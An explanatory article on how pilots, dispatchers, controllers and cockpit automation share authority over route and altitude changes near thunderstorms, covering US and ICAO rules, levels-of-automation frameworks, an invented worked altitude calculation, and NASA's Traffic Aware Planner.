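# How pilots and automated systems share authority over flight decisions, with storm avoidance as the example

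## Who decides where an airliner flies, and what automation can take over

People choose an airliner's route and cruising altitude before departure, but crews often have to change one or both in the air. Thunderstorms are a common reason. Large storms bring severe turbulence, hail and lightning, and can rise above the altitude at which jets cruise, so crews fly around them or, where there is room, over them. Finding a good way past a storm requires combining information about the storm, the wind, the fuel on board and the other traffic. Software now does part of that work. Some of it only displays the weather, some proposes a new route, and a few aircraft systems act without waiting for a pilot to agree.

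Three people have a say in such a change under US airline rules. The captain (the "pilot in command" in the regulations) is in charge of the aircraft and its crew. The dispatcher, an airline employee on the ground, plans flights and follows their progress. The air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart by issuing clearances, which are permissions to fly a given route or altitude. Pilots and controllers express cruising altitudes as flight levels (FL), in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so FL350 is about 35,000 feet.

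Authority here means the power to put a decision into effect or to stop it. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whoever or whatever made the decision. The law is mostly designed to give both to the same person, but automation can separate them.

### What the captain, the controller and the dispatcher may each decide

In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes the captain directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. *Rules of the Air* (2024), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, similarly gives the captain final authority over the aircraft while in command. The ICAO rules apply without exception over the high seas.

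Even with final authority over the flight, a captain cannot change altitude at will. Under the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a captain who has accepted a clearance may depart from it only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a command from the aircraft's collision avoidance system. A captain at FL350 who wants to climb over a storm must therefore request an amended clearance. Under ICAO rules, the request includes the aircraft's identification, the new level, the planned speed at that level and, if applicable, revised times for the points ahead. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the captain may ask for a different clearance, and the controller will issue one if practicable.

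An air traffic control clearance is meant to prevent collisions between known aircraft and does not authorise unsafe flying, according to *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. A controller who approves FL390 has assessed the traffic at that level. The captain must still decide whether it is high enough above the storm top, the height the thunderstorm reaches.

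When an in-flight emergency calls for immediate action, the captain may break any of the general operating rules in the same part of the US code, but only as far as the emergency requires. The captain must then tell the controller as soon as possible, and must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. So when a storm poses an immediate danger, the captain can turn away even if the controller has refused permission. A crew that has not recognised the danger, however, has no reason to use this power.

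The dispatcher's authority is strongest before take-off. Each scheduled airline flight needs a dispatch release, a document that sets out the conditions for the flight. Under the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the captain and the dispatcher may sign it only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop the flight by declining to sign. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), a guide for airlines and inspectors, explains that joint responsibility forces two people to coordinate closely, which should reduce errors in decisions. In flight, both must agree to any change that requires amending the release. If either learns of a hazard on the route, the two should talk and reassess the plan, and the airline must be able to connect them within four minutes under normal conditions. The guide also warns airlines not to let marketing and financial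 motives override either person's safety concerns. This guidance followed a fatal accident in January 2000, after which US investigators recommended that airlines stop suggesting continued flight for the sake of the schedule.

It is less clear how far a dispatcher can overrule a captain once the aircraft is flying. Alan Pechman, who manages international dispatch at American Airlines, writes in *The Flight Dispatcher role* that the dispatcher has equal authority to delay, cancel or divert a flight for safety. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) divides authority less evenly. The captain commands the aircraft and crew during flight time, while the dispatcher monitors the flight, passes on safety information, and cancels or redispatches the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned.

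An FAA legal interpretation (2010) covers open disagreement between the dispatcher and the captain. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency must notify the captain, find out what the captain has decided and record it. The dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, and may declare one alone only when contact with the captain is impossible or has been lost. However, if the dispatcher has identified an unsafe condition and the captain judges it safer to continue, the regulations treat the situation as an emergency, so the captain must use emergency powers to continue and answer for the decision afterwards.

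### Who knows what

The crew and the dispatcher, who share these decisions, also have different information. *Cooperative Automation Supporting Pilot-Dispatch Negotiation of Enroute Trajectory Change Requests*, by the NASA researchers Idris, Harrison and Wing, lists the differences. The crew has the aircraft's own weather radar, the view from the window, the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast, and accurate figures for the aircraft's weight and speed. The dispatcher has ground-based forecasts and knows the restrictions on traffic flow and the needs of the airline's other flights. In one of the paper's examples, the pilot's preferred route runs into weather that only the ground forecast shows, and the dispatcher's route runs into weather that only the aircraft's radar shows. They need each other's information to find a path that avoids both areas of weather.

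If pilots, controllers and dispatchers do not share information, the person with the power to decide can make a bad choice that looks sensible from the cockpit. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) examines a case in which a flight crew and a controller, each acting within their authority, agreed on a change that solved the immediate problem. The dispatcher had weather data showing that the change was dangerous, but nobody consulted the dispatcher.

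Smith and colleagues found drawbacks in two possible remedies. The first is to give crews weather displays that cover a wider area. But a pilot with direct access to everything relevant would have too much to take in, and pilots with better displays might call the dispatcher less often, which would weaken the second check that dispatchers provide. The second is software that alerts the dispatcher whenever a flight changes significantly. Dispatchers might come to rely on the alerts and miss cases the designers had not foreseen, especially those where the danger is that a crew fails to act. Smith and colleagues generally advised giving control to whoever has the knowledge and data, or making sure that the people who have them talk to each other, and keeping some redundancy in case neither works.

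### Answerable for a choice one could not check

Under ICAO rules, the captain is responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not". This wording predates modern software but still applies to it. The captain remains responsible when the first officer or the autopilot is flying, including when the autopilot follows a route that a computer chose.

Answering for the computer's choice is an ordinary part of command when the captain can check that choice, but it becomes a trap when checking is impossible in practice. For example, a program might combine wind forecasts, storm predictions and traffic data that the crew cannot see, and display a single recommended altitude. The captain can refuse it, but with only a few minutes to decide and no independent grounds for refusing, that formal authority is of little use. If the recommendation is wrong, the captain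 still answers for it. David Woods, a researcher in cognitive engineering, called this the responsibility-authority double bind. The captain can accept whatever the machine proposes, and so add nothing to safety, or distrust all of it and lose its benefit. Before the programs now in cockpits existed, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described how automation was creating jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

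How much a person can check depends on how the airline arranges the task. From January to May 2025, American Airlines tested routes intended to avoid contrails, the clouds of ice crystals that form behind aircraft and can warm the climate. According to Pechman, the flight-planning software offered dispatchers a contrail-avoiding route on selected flights from the United States to Europe. The dispatcher could accept or reject it after weighing factors such as weather, fuel and arrival time, and the captain could then accept or decline the resulting plan. The airline did not ask dispatchers to assess the climate effect, which researchers at Google and Breakthrough Energy did afterwards using satellite images. Dispatchers and captains thus kept the judgements that they had the knowledge to make and were legally answerable for, while the researchers made the one that dispatchers and captains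 could not check. Workload was still a concern, because a dispatcher follows many flights at once, while a captain has only one.

An FAA human factors design standard, which draws on the work of Charles Billings, requires that the user be in control of a system and the automation subservient. It also advises designers to automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing the person's involvement or awareness of the situation. This advice is harder to follow than the first requirement, which a designer can meet by adding a "reject" button.

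### Ten levels, four stages and a ladder of authority

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and computers comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels of automation. In the wording that later became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

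The scale describes choosing and acting but covers little of the work that comes before a choice. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Near a storm, gathering means collecting radar returns, forecasts and traffic positions. Analysis means estimating where the storm will be when the aircraft arrives and how much fuel each route past it would use. A person or an automated system then selects a route, and either one can make the aircraft fly it.

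Idris and colleagues split a weather reroute in nearly the same way, into information acquisition, impact assessment, route selection and route implementation. In the last phase, the pilot has to request the route change from the controller. NASA's Traffic Aware Planner, the cockpit program in their study, is highly automated in the first three phases and hardly at all in the fourth, a difference that a single rating from 1 to 10 would not show. The program searches for better routes, tests them against known traffic and hazards, and displays the results. The pilot then decides whether to ask the controller for a new route.

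For the narrower matter of who can make a decision take effect, or stop it, five steps are enough. They form an authority ladder.

| Step | Who can make the decision take effect | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | The person, who also has to work out what to do | Weather radar shows storm cells ahead |
| The machine recommends | The person, who has to carry out the proposal | A planning tool displays a shorter way around a storm, and the pilot may request it |
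| The machine acts with consent | The machine, once the person approves | The flight management computer holds a new route as a draft until a pilot activates it, and the autopilot then follows it |
| The machine acts unless vetoed | The machine, if the person does not stop it | After a loss of cabin pressure, some autopilots begin an emergency descent if the crew does not respond |
| The machine acts with priority | The machine, even against the person's command | In normal operation, the computers of a fly-by-wire Airbus keep the wing below its stalling angle even if the pilot pulls fully back |

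Software on the first two steps is a decision aid, which informs or recommends but does not carry out the choice. On the older scale, recommendation covers levels 2 to 4, consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. Levels 7 to 9 have no fixed place on the ladder because they differ in what the computer tells the person and do not specify whether the person can still reverse its actions. The European Union's aviation regulator has since drawn up its own scale for AI, from assistance to advanced automation.

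If a pilot is busy on the radio and does not answer, an automated system that requires consent does nothing, while one that is subject to veto goes ahead. Which is safer depends on the hazard. If the crew of a depressurised aircraft is unconscious, the system must act without waiting for an answer. A reroute around a storm usually leaves time to ask, and going ahead without an answer could take the aircraft towards weather that only its crew can see.

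Organisations face the same choice when they divide authority among people. Smith and colleagues traced how authority over route planning before departure changed in the US. At first, FAA traffic managers, who regulate the flow of flights across the country, controlled routes directly. Under the next system, management by permission, airlines proposed routes and traffic managers approved them. That gave way to management by exception, in which an airline's choice of route stands unless a traffic manager intervenes. Airlines gained from the last change, but less than they could have. Under the permission system, dispatchers had learned about congestion from their conversations with traffic managers. Once they no longer had to ask for approval, many of those conversations stopped, so dispatchers knew less about congestion when they chose routes.

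### The objection that work cannot simply be divided

Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers cannot divide up a job by listing what people do better and what machines do better. Engineers have long drawn up such lists, which gave the paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, its title ("men are better at, machines are better at"). The lists assume that a task is a fixed quantity, so that whatever the computer takes over comes off the person's share. Levels and stages can suggest the same thing. Dekker and Woods proposed that designers ask how to make people and automation "get along together" rather than who does what.

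Without a route-planning tool, for example, a pilot who wants a way around a storm studies the radar, considers two or three headings and estimates the fuel for each. The pilot learns about the storm by doing this. When a tool does the search, the pilot still appears to have the final choice, but has to judge a finished answer without having worked through the alternatives. The pilot also has a new task, which is to learn where the tool tends to go wrong. The dispatchers who stopped talking to traffic managers lost knowledge in a similar way, although no computer had taken over their work.

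Defenders of levels and stages reply that the framework never required anyone to treat tasks as interchangeable. Under the 2000 model, the designer chooses a provisional level for each stage, examines how it affects the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then revises it. Sheridan remarked that others had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The defenders can also point to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which reports a simulation in which 30 people worked at various levels of automation and the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Knowing the level therefore helps a designer predict how people will cope when the automation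 fails.

The argument continued for years. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on how researchers model people and automation opened with an essay by David Kaber on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation. The 1999 experiment partly supports both sides. The level of automation made a measurable difference, as the defenders argue. But people recovered badly because the automation had changed what they practised and attended to while it was working, which is close to Dekker and Woods's point. A step on the authority ladder therefore determines who can stop a decision, but that person's work may no longer give them the knowledge to see that they should.

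## Choosing an altitude near a storm: a worked example

To catch a bad altitude recommendation, a pilot needs to know roughly what goes into a good one. Near a thunderstorm, that includes the hazards around the storm, the height of its top, how much it could change before the aircraft arrives, and how much fuel each way past it would use. Most of these are uncertain, so software that recommends an altitude contains a decision about how much risk to accept.

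### Hazards in and around the storm

Turbulence matters most when choosing an altitude near a storm. Inside the cloud, it is strongest between rising and sinking columns of air, and a severe storm can destroy an aircraft. According to the FAA's *Aviation Weather Handbook* (2026), aircraft have met turbulence several thousand feet above severe storms and up to 20 miles to the side. They may also meet it 20 miles or more from the edge of the anvil, the flat cloud that spreads out from a storm's top. Climbing inside a storm brings little relief because turbulence there varies little with height, according to recent studies cited in *Safety of Flight*, a chapter of the FAA's manual for pilots.

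Hail forms when frozen drops collect more water and grow. Stones more than half an inch across can seriously damage an aircraft within seconds, according to the FAA advisory circular *Thunderstorms* (2013). Strong updrafts can throw hail out of the cloud into clear air. The FAA Safety Briefing (2026), a magazine mainly for private pilots, reports that most hail is within 2 nautical miles of the storm but that it can travel 6 to 18 miles from the updraft.

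Icing and lightning are usually smaller concerns at cruising altitude. Ice builds up when supercooled water, which is still liquid below its freezing point, hits the aircraft and freezes. This happens fastest between 0°C and -15°C, while the air at 35,000 feet is typically below -50°C. A strong updraft can carry supercooled water to levels as cold as -40°C, but most jets cruise above those levels. Lightning strikes are most likely near the freezing level. They can damage radios and navigation equipment or briefly blind a pilot, but they very rarely cause serious accidents. Both hazards would matter more to a crew that tried to descend beneath the storm, which the FAA advises against.

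### What radar does not show

An airliner's weather radar detects rain and wet hail. Some sets can also detect turbulence where there is precipitation, but none can detect it in clear air. Heavy rain can absorb or reflect the whole signal, leaving a "shadow" that may hide a second storm behind the first. Crews have to tilt the antenna up and down to find storms at altitudes other than their own.

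Ground radar covers a wider area, but its images reach the cockpit late. The weather on the display may be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown beside it. In that time, an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 112 to 150 nautical miles. A single thunderstorm cell typically lasts about 30 minutes, so it may have gone through more than half its life since the radar scanned it.

The FAA therefore recommends ground radar images for planning a route around a whole area of storms, and warns pilots not to rely on them alone to find a way between storms. The *Thunderstorms* chapter in the 2022 edition of the FAA's weather handbook left out the words "Do not" from this warning. Read literally, it told pilots to use the images as their only means of finding a path through. The 2026 edition restored the words. A pilot who knew about the delay could have spotted the mistake, but the sentence gave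 no reason that would have helped anyone else spot it.

### How far away, and how far above

The FAA advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from any storm that is severe or gives an intense radar echo, and to fly between two such echoes only if they are at least 40 miles apart. The distance can be smaller for weaker storms, where severe turbulence extends to about 10 miles. If storms cover six-tenths of an area, the FAA advises going around the whole area. It also advises pilots to regard any storm with a top at 35,000 feet or higher as extremely hazardous.

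There is no equally clear figure for vertical distance. The FAA Safety Briefing says that flying over a storm is sometimes an option and stresses clearance from its top, but gives no number. Many pilots know an older rule of at least 1,000 feet of clearance for every 10 knots of wind at the cloud top. Aviationweather.ws' *Do's and Don'ts of Thunderstorm Flying*, which reproduces an older FAA list, includes this rule. The manual for an airborne radar, *PRIMUS 660 Digital Weather Radar System*, reprints the FAA's reasoning that aircraft sometimes met significant turbulence as much as 10,000 feet above the cloud when the wind at the storm top exceeded 100 knots. The FAA allowed pilots to reduce the 10,000 feet by 1,000 feet for each 10 knots less wind.

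The rule is missing from the 2013 circular, which replaced a 1983 edition, and from the lists of storm advice in the current pilot manual and the 2022 handbook. It is best treated as a rule of thumb. The older list applied it to severe storms and added that most aircraft could not climb high enough to follow it. The rule also depends only on the wind, so it would require no clearance in calm air and makes no allowance for a storm that is still growing.

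Sauer, Steiner and colleagues (2016) argue in *Flight Planning and Execution With Multiple Weather Hazards* that aircraft must go around thunderstorms rather than over them in every phase of flight, because the hazards extend below, through and above the cloud. Turbulence and icing not caused by thunderstorms often occur in shallow layers, which an aircraft may be able to avoid by changing altitude.

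### Predicting when pilots will turn away

A program that proposes routes past storms can learn which areas to avoid from what pilots do. The Convective Weather Avoidance Model, developed by MIT Lincoln Laboratory with NASA, estimates how likely pilots are to deviate around a given area of stormy weather. *An Exploratory Study of Modeling Enroute Pilot Convective Storm Flight Deviation Behavior* (DeLaura and Evans, 2006) described the original version. When the laboratory revised it, *Modeling Convective Weather Avoidance in Enroute Airspace* (DeLaura, Robinson and colleagues, 2008) explained that such a model was needed because future traffic systems would have to automatically generate routes that pilots would find acceptable.

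The model mainly uses two measurements from ground radar: the echo top, which is the greatest height at which the radar receives a return above a set strength, and the amount of liquid water in the column of air, which indicates how intense the storm is. It combines these with the aircraft's altitude to give a probability of deviation, from 0 to 1, for each place and time. Its developers derived these probabilities by comparing the planned routes of real flights with the routes actually flown.

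A probability of 0.8 therefore means that about 80% of pilots would be expected to avoid the weather. It does not mean an 80% chance of harm, although on research flights in 2008, light and moderate turbulence was more common where the model gave a high probability of deviation.

In *Evaluation of Enroute Convective Weather Avoidance Models*, Matthews and DeLaura tested the model against planned and observed flights. It was wrong most often when aircraft flew close to the height of the echo tops, and where storms were weak. In *Use of Aircraft-Based Data to Evaluate Factors in Pilot Decision Making*, Crowe, DeLaura and Matthews suggest two reasons. Pilots flying near the tops can often see the storm and base their decisions on details that ground radar cannot pick up. They also consider the alternatives, so a pilot might make a small detour around moderate weather for a smoother ride, but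 fly through stronger weather if avoiding it would take a detour of one or two hundred miles.

On 14 August 2008, a research jet flew past and through the same group of storms in Minnesota and Iowa several times, in conditions that the model handles badly. On one pass at 34,000 feet, the model gave a 0.8 probability that a pilot would deviate. The crew could see a gap between two storm cells, too small for the model to resolve. They flew through it in smooth air, and the pilot would have been confident enough to do so with passengers on board. When they returned at 38,000 feet about ten minutes later, the gap was closing, and they had to turn sharply and met moderate turbulence.

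The pilots also misjudged the weather. They mistook a harmless sheet of cloud for a turbulent anvil. Later, at 41,000 feet, they expected to fly easily over a cell 15 nautical miles ahead. Within about two minutes they saw it growing very rapidly and turned sharply to avoid it. This was the roughest encounter of the flight. Earlier, an observer using ground radar had seen another storm top rise 2,000 feet in about a minute. On one side of the storms, the wind at the aircraft's altitude was 5 knots or less, so the old rule would require only 500 feet of clearance there.

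One flight is not enough to establish how often pilots or the model are wrong, but these mistakes had different causes. The model lacked information about what was visible from the cockpit, while the pilots could not see growth hidden beneath the cloud. Crowe and colleagues suggest that software should offer the pilot the best few options and let the pilot send the preferred one to the controller. They also note that it is hard to determine a pilot's "cost function", meaning how the pilot weighs the drawbacks of a detour against the risk of continuing. A program that recommends an altitude needs to express that weighting in numbers.

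### The calculation

This example is invented, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An eastbound jet is at FL350, flying at 450 knots towards a line of storms 150 nautical miles ahead. It can climb no higher than FL390. The storm tops are forecast to be at 34,000 feet when the jet arrives, with a 40-knot wind at that height. The penalty for climbing over the line at FL390 is equivalent to 150 kg of fuel, and the penalty for going around it is equivalent to 450 kg. The example treats flight levels as exact heights in feet, although real ones shift slightly with air pressure.

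The old rule calls for 4,000 feet of clearance in 40 knots of wind, so the aircraft must be at 38,000 feet or higher. Eastbound flights normally use odd-numbered levels, so the nearest options are FL370 and FL390. FL370 is only 3,000 feet above the forecast top, while FL390 is 5,000 feet above it, 1,000 feet more than the rule calls for.

**If a program treats the forecast as certain**, both FL390 and the detour appear safe, and it recommends climbing to FL390 because that burns 300 kg less fuel. The software pilots used in a 1994 experiment also treated forecasts as certain, and Sauer and colleagues noted in 2016 that US traffic management still relied on forecasts of this kind.

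**Allow for error.** Suppose that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3,000 feet. At FL390 the aircraft keeps its 4,000 feet of clearance only if the storm top is no higher than 35,000 feet. That is 1,000 feet above the forecast, or one-third of a standard deviation:

P(top above 35,000 ft) = P(Z > 1,000 ÷ 3,000) = P(Z > 0.33) ≈ 0.37

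Z is the error measured in standard deviations. The "safe" altitude has a 37% chance of providing too little clearance. 35,000 feet also happens to be the height at which the FAA regards a storm as extremely hazardous, so the storm has a 37% chance of falling into that category.

**Put a price on a breach.** To compare this risk with fuel, the program needs a penalty for flying with less than 4,000 feet of clearance. Call it *L*, in kilograms of fuel. The expected cost of FL390 is then 150 + 0.37*L*, while going around costs 450. The two are equal when:

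*L* = (450 − 150) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 810 kg

If the penalty for a breach is above about 810 kg, going around is the better choice. The table also includes staying at FL350 and is based on the assumption that the detour keeps a safe distance from the storms.

| Option | Extra fuel | Chance of less than 4,000 ft of clearance | Chance that the top reaches the aircraft's altitude | Expected cost if *L* = 500 kg | Expected cost if *L* = 1,000 kg |
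|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at FL350 | 0 kg | 84% | 37% | 420 kg | 840 kg |
| Climb to FL390 | 150 kg | 37% | 5% | 335 kg | 520 kg |
| Go around | 450 kg | 0% | 0% | 450 kg | 450 kg |

For the same weather, forecast and aircraft, the program recommends FL390 with a penalty of 500 kg and going around with a penalty of 1,000 kg. With a penalty below about 320 kg, the option with the lowest total is to stay at FL350, where the aircraft would probably have too little clearance.

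The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the standard deviation is 2,000 feet, the chance of a breach at FL390 falls to 31% and the break-even value rises to about 970 kg. If the wind at the top is 50 knots instead of 40, the rule requires 5,000 feet, which uses up the spare margin. The chance of a breach is then 50%, and the break-even value falls to 600 kg. If the route passes over two cells in a line of storms and their forecast errors are independent, the chance of too little clearance over at least one is about 60%. Neighbouring storms grow in similar air, so their errors are likely to be related and the true figure would probably lie between 37% and 60%.

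Real forecasts may not provide the numbers needed for this calculation. *On Maximizing Safety in Stochastic Aircraft Trajectory Planning with Uncertain Thunderstorm Development* (2018) describes a route planner that accounts for uncertainty. The short-range forecasts it used predicted where the centres of storm cells would move, but not how the cells would grow or shrink, so the planner needed its own statistical model of how storms develop.

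### Who sets the price

The penalty of 810 kg of fuel is a stand-in for the consequences of passing too close to a storm top. Passengers may notice nothing, or people may be injured. A single penalty also treats a shortfall of 100 feet the same as a storm that reaches the aircraft. The storm has only a 5% chance of reaching the aircraft at FL390, but that would be especially serious because the aircraft could not climb any higher. According to the FAA handbook, some jets at high weights and altitudes also have only a few knots between their cruising speed and the speeds at which they begin to buffet, so turbulence can more easily lead to a loss of control.

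The software company, the airline or the captain could set the penalty. If the software company sets it, a programmer who is not answerable for the flight may decide months in advance how much risk a crew will be advised to take. The airline knows more about its costs, but it also pays for the fuel, which gives it a reason to set the penalty low. The captain is answerable for the flight and can consider the conditions that day, but few captains would know how to express a near miss with a storm in kilograms of fuel, and two captains could reasonably choose different values.

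A regulator or airline could instead set a limit on the probability of a breach. Under a 5% limit, with the same wind and the same forecast error, the program could recommend FL390 only if the forecast top were at about 30,000 feet or lower. No one would then have to express the harm of a breach as an amount of fuel, but someone would still have to choose the 5% limit.

Thresholds like this can make a large difference to a route. Sauer and colleagues simulated a flight from Houston to Norfolk, Virginia, using real weather from November 2015. The route was 0.5% longer than the direct one when the program avoided only severe storms, and 14.3% longer when it also avoided moderate storms. Avoiding storms also meant more time in moderate turbulence than on the direct route, because the program was not set to avoid turbulence.

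A better display would let the captain make the trade-off without choosing a value for *L*. It could show that FL390 saves 300 kg compared with going around but has a 37% chance of giving less than 4,000 feet of clearance. The captain could then judge whether the saving is worth the risk, whereas a display that shows only "FL390" hides that there is a choice to make.

### About ten minutes to decide

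The aircraft will reach the storm line in 20 minutes. If the crew chooses to climb, the aircraft should be level at FL390 before it comes within 20 nautical miles of the line. That point is 130 nautical miles ahead, or about 17 minutes away at 450 knots. Allowing 4 minutes for the climb and 3 minutes to get a clearance leaves about 10 minutes to notice the problem, compare the options and decide.

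| Event | Minutes from now | Distance from the storm line |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the conflict | 0 | 150 nautical miles |
| Latest time to request the climb | 10.3 | 72.5 nautical miles |
| Controller approves it | 13.3 | 50 nautical miles |
| Aircraft is level at FL390 | 17.3 | 20 nautical miles |

This schedule assumes that the controller approves the climb. If the controller refuses it at 13.3 minutes because of other traffic, the crew must request a detour instead. If that takes another 3 minutes, the aircraft will be about 27 nautical miles from the line by the time it can turn, and only one minute from the 20-mile point. A crew that wants to keep the detour available must therefore decide earlier or ask the controller about both options at once.

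Waiting can also help, because the crew may get better information. Suppose that after five minutes a new estimate puts the top at 33,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 2,000 feet. The chance of a breach at FL390 would drop from 37% to 16%, and the break-even value would rise to about 1,900 kg. But the new estimate could just as easily be worse, and the detour may get longer as the aircraft approaches the storm.

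Crews can also learn from aircraft ahead of them, and the FAA advises them to listen for other pilots' reports on the radio. Controllers sometimes do something similar when deciding whether to reopen a route that storms have closed. *Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather* (2026) describes how controllers ask one aircraft, called a pathfinder, to try the route first, because forecasts and observations are not precise enough for them to decide. On 31 July 2024, a Delta Air Lines pathfinder tried a closed departure route but had to divert to another because of the weather.

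### The same recommendation on the authority ladder

Suppose the software treats the forecast as certain and selects FL390. What happens next depends on how much authority the software has. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical and assume that the software can request a clearance from the controller by itself.

| Step | What the pilot sees | What the pilot must do | If nobody responds |
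|---|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | The storm line and its forecast top, but no proposed altitude | Work out the clearance, compare the options and request one | The aircraft stays at FL350 |
| The machine recommends | "FL390", perhaps with the fuel saving | Check the proposal, request the clearance and start the climb | The aircraft stays at FL350 |
| The machine acts with consent | A climb to FL390, ready for approval | Check and approve it; the software handles the rest once the controller agrees | The aircraft stays at FL350 |
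| The machine acts unless vetoed | A planned climb to FL390 and a countdown | Find any error and stop the climb before time runs out | The aircraft climbs to FL390 if the controller agrees |
| The machine acts with priority | A notice that the aircraft will climb | Nothing the pilot does can stop it | The aircraft climbs to FL390 if the controller agrees |

At the first step, the pilot has to do the calculation and will probably notice that FL390 leaves only 1,000 feet to spare. At the second step, where NASA's Traffic Aware Planner also operates, the software provides a finished answer and the pilot has to find its weakness. That is hard if the screen doesn't show the forecast top, its likely error and the clearance the software used. Moving to consent makes the answer easier to accept without making it easier to check.

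Doing nothing is the most dangerous option in this example, so requiring consent is less cautious than it might seem. If a busy crew doesn't respond, the aircraft stays at FL350, with a 37% chance that the storm top will reach its altitude. Under a veto system, the aircraft would climb to FL390 if the crew didn't respond, and that chance would be 5%. The recommendation is flawed, but following it is safer than ignoring the storm. A consent system therefore needs an alarm that becomes more urgent as the ten minutes run out.

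The veto system has a different weakness. If the crew sees a growing storm top that is missing from the forecast, they must recognise the problem and intervene before the countdown ends. A short countdown would leave much of the ten minutes unused. The designer could let it run for most of that time, or make the detour the default, since a detour is safer if the forecast puts the storm top too low.

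The controller is unlikely to catch the error at any step, because he or she checks FL390 only for traffic. At the last two steps, the controller might receive a request that no pilot had considered, and could reasonably assume that the crew had checked the weather. If the automated system had priority, the captain would still be responsible for a climb that nobody on board could stop.

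## NASA's Traffic Aware Planner: route and altitude advice in the cockpit

Airline crews often ask controllers for a shortcut, or for a higher altitude once the aircraft has burned fuel and become lighter. Underwood and Ballard (2021), in *Environmental Benefits Assessment of the Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests Concept*, explain that crews mostly choose these requests by rules of thumb and know little about the traffic and airspace restrictions that might lead a controller to refuse. NASA proposed Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests (TASAR) to improve the requests, and built a prototype program, the Traffic Aware Planner, to test the concept. The program ran on a cockpit tablet and looked for changes that would save fuel or time. It received data from the aircraft's systems but could not send any back, so it could recommend a change but not carry it out.

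### How the program produced a recommendation

The program first collected the aircraft's position, speed, weight and planned route from the aircraft, along with the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. It also downloaded data on winds, storms and the schedules of closed airspace from the internet. It updated the wind data once an hour and treated the winds as constant within each prediction.

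A genetic algorithm then generated candidate routes and altitudes. This type of algorithm imitates natural selection by creating many candidates, scoring them, and combining and altering the better ones to make the next batch. According to NASA, it processed 400 to 800 candidates a minute. The program used a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the fuel and time each would take. A conflict check removed any route or altitude that would run into known traffic, closed airspace or a storm.

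Woods, Vivona and colleagues describe the pilot's display in *Traffic Aware Planner for Cockpit-based Trajectory Optimization*. Once a minute, the screen offered up to three suggestions: a new route, a new altitude, and a combination of the two. Each showed the predicted effect on fuel and time. A green border marked the best one, and a map displayed it automatically. If the pilot selected a suggestion, it stayed on the screen and the program rechecked it for conflicts every ten seconds. New routes had at most two waypoints that were not on the original route, and all waypoints had names, so the pilot could easily read them out over the radio.

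Before asking the controller for a change, the crew were expected to discuss the suggestion and compare it with the weather radar and the flight management computer. Large changes could also require the dispatcher's agreement. Woods and colleagues give a typical threshold of more than 100 nautical miles sideways or at least 4,000 feet up or down. The climb from FL350 to FL390 in the worked example would meet it. The pilot then made the request in the usual way and, if the controller agreed, entered the change into the flight management computer by hand.

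Pilots chose whether the program should save fuel, time or overall cost. They could also limit the number of new waypoints and pick a point beyond which the program should not change the route. In a separate manual mode, the pilot entered a route or altitude, and the program calculated its effects and checked it for conflicts.

The automatic mode offered only changes that improved on the current route, which limited its use near a storm. In the worked example, climbing and going around both burn more fuel than staying at FL350, so a program set to save fuel would suggest neither. When the automatic mode found no improvement, it greyed out all three buttons, which Woods and colleagues interpret as a sign that the aircraft is already on the best route available. The grey buttons did not mean that the route ahead was safe, and a crew could see them while flying towards a storm. NASA did not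 intend the program as a tool for avoiding weather, and the pilot could still enter the climb in manual mode.

### What counted as a storm

Pilots can interpret the colours of a radar image, but a search algorithm needs a sharp boundary around the airspace it must avoid. *Weather Design Considerations for the TASAR Traffic Aware Planner*, by Lewis, Burke and colleagues, describes how a NASA ground server drew those boundaries. The server outlined each area where the radar echo exceeded 40 dBZ, which corresponds to moderate or moderate-to-heavy rain. It then simplified the outline, added 5 nautical miles on every side, and extended the shape from the ground to a ceiling to form a block. The program rejected every candidate that would enter a block while the block was active.

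The blocks started at the ground, so the program never suggested flying under a storm, which agrees with the FAA's advice. It treated the air above the ceiling as clear, contrary to the advice of Sauer and colleagues.

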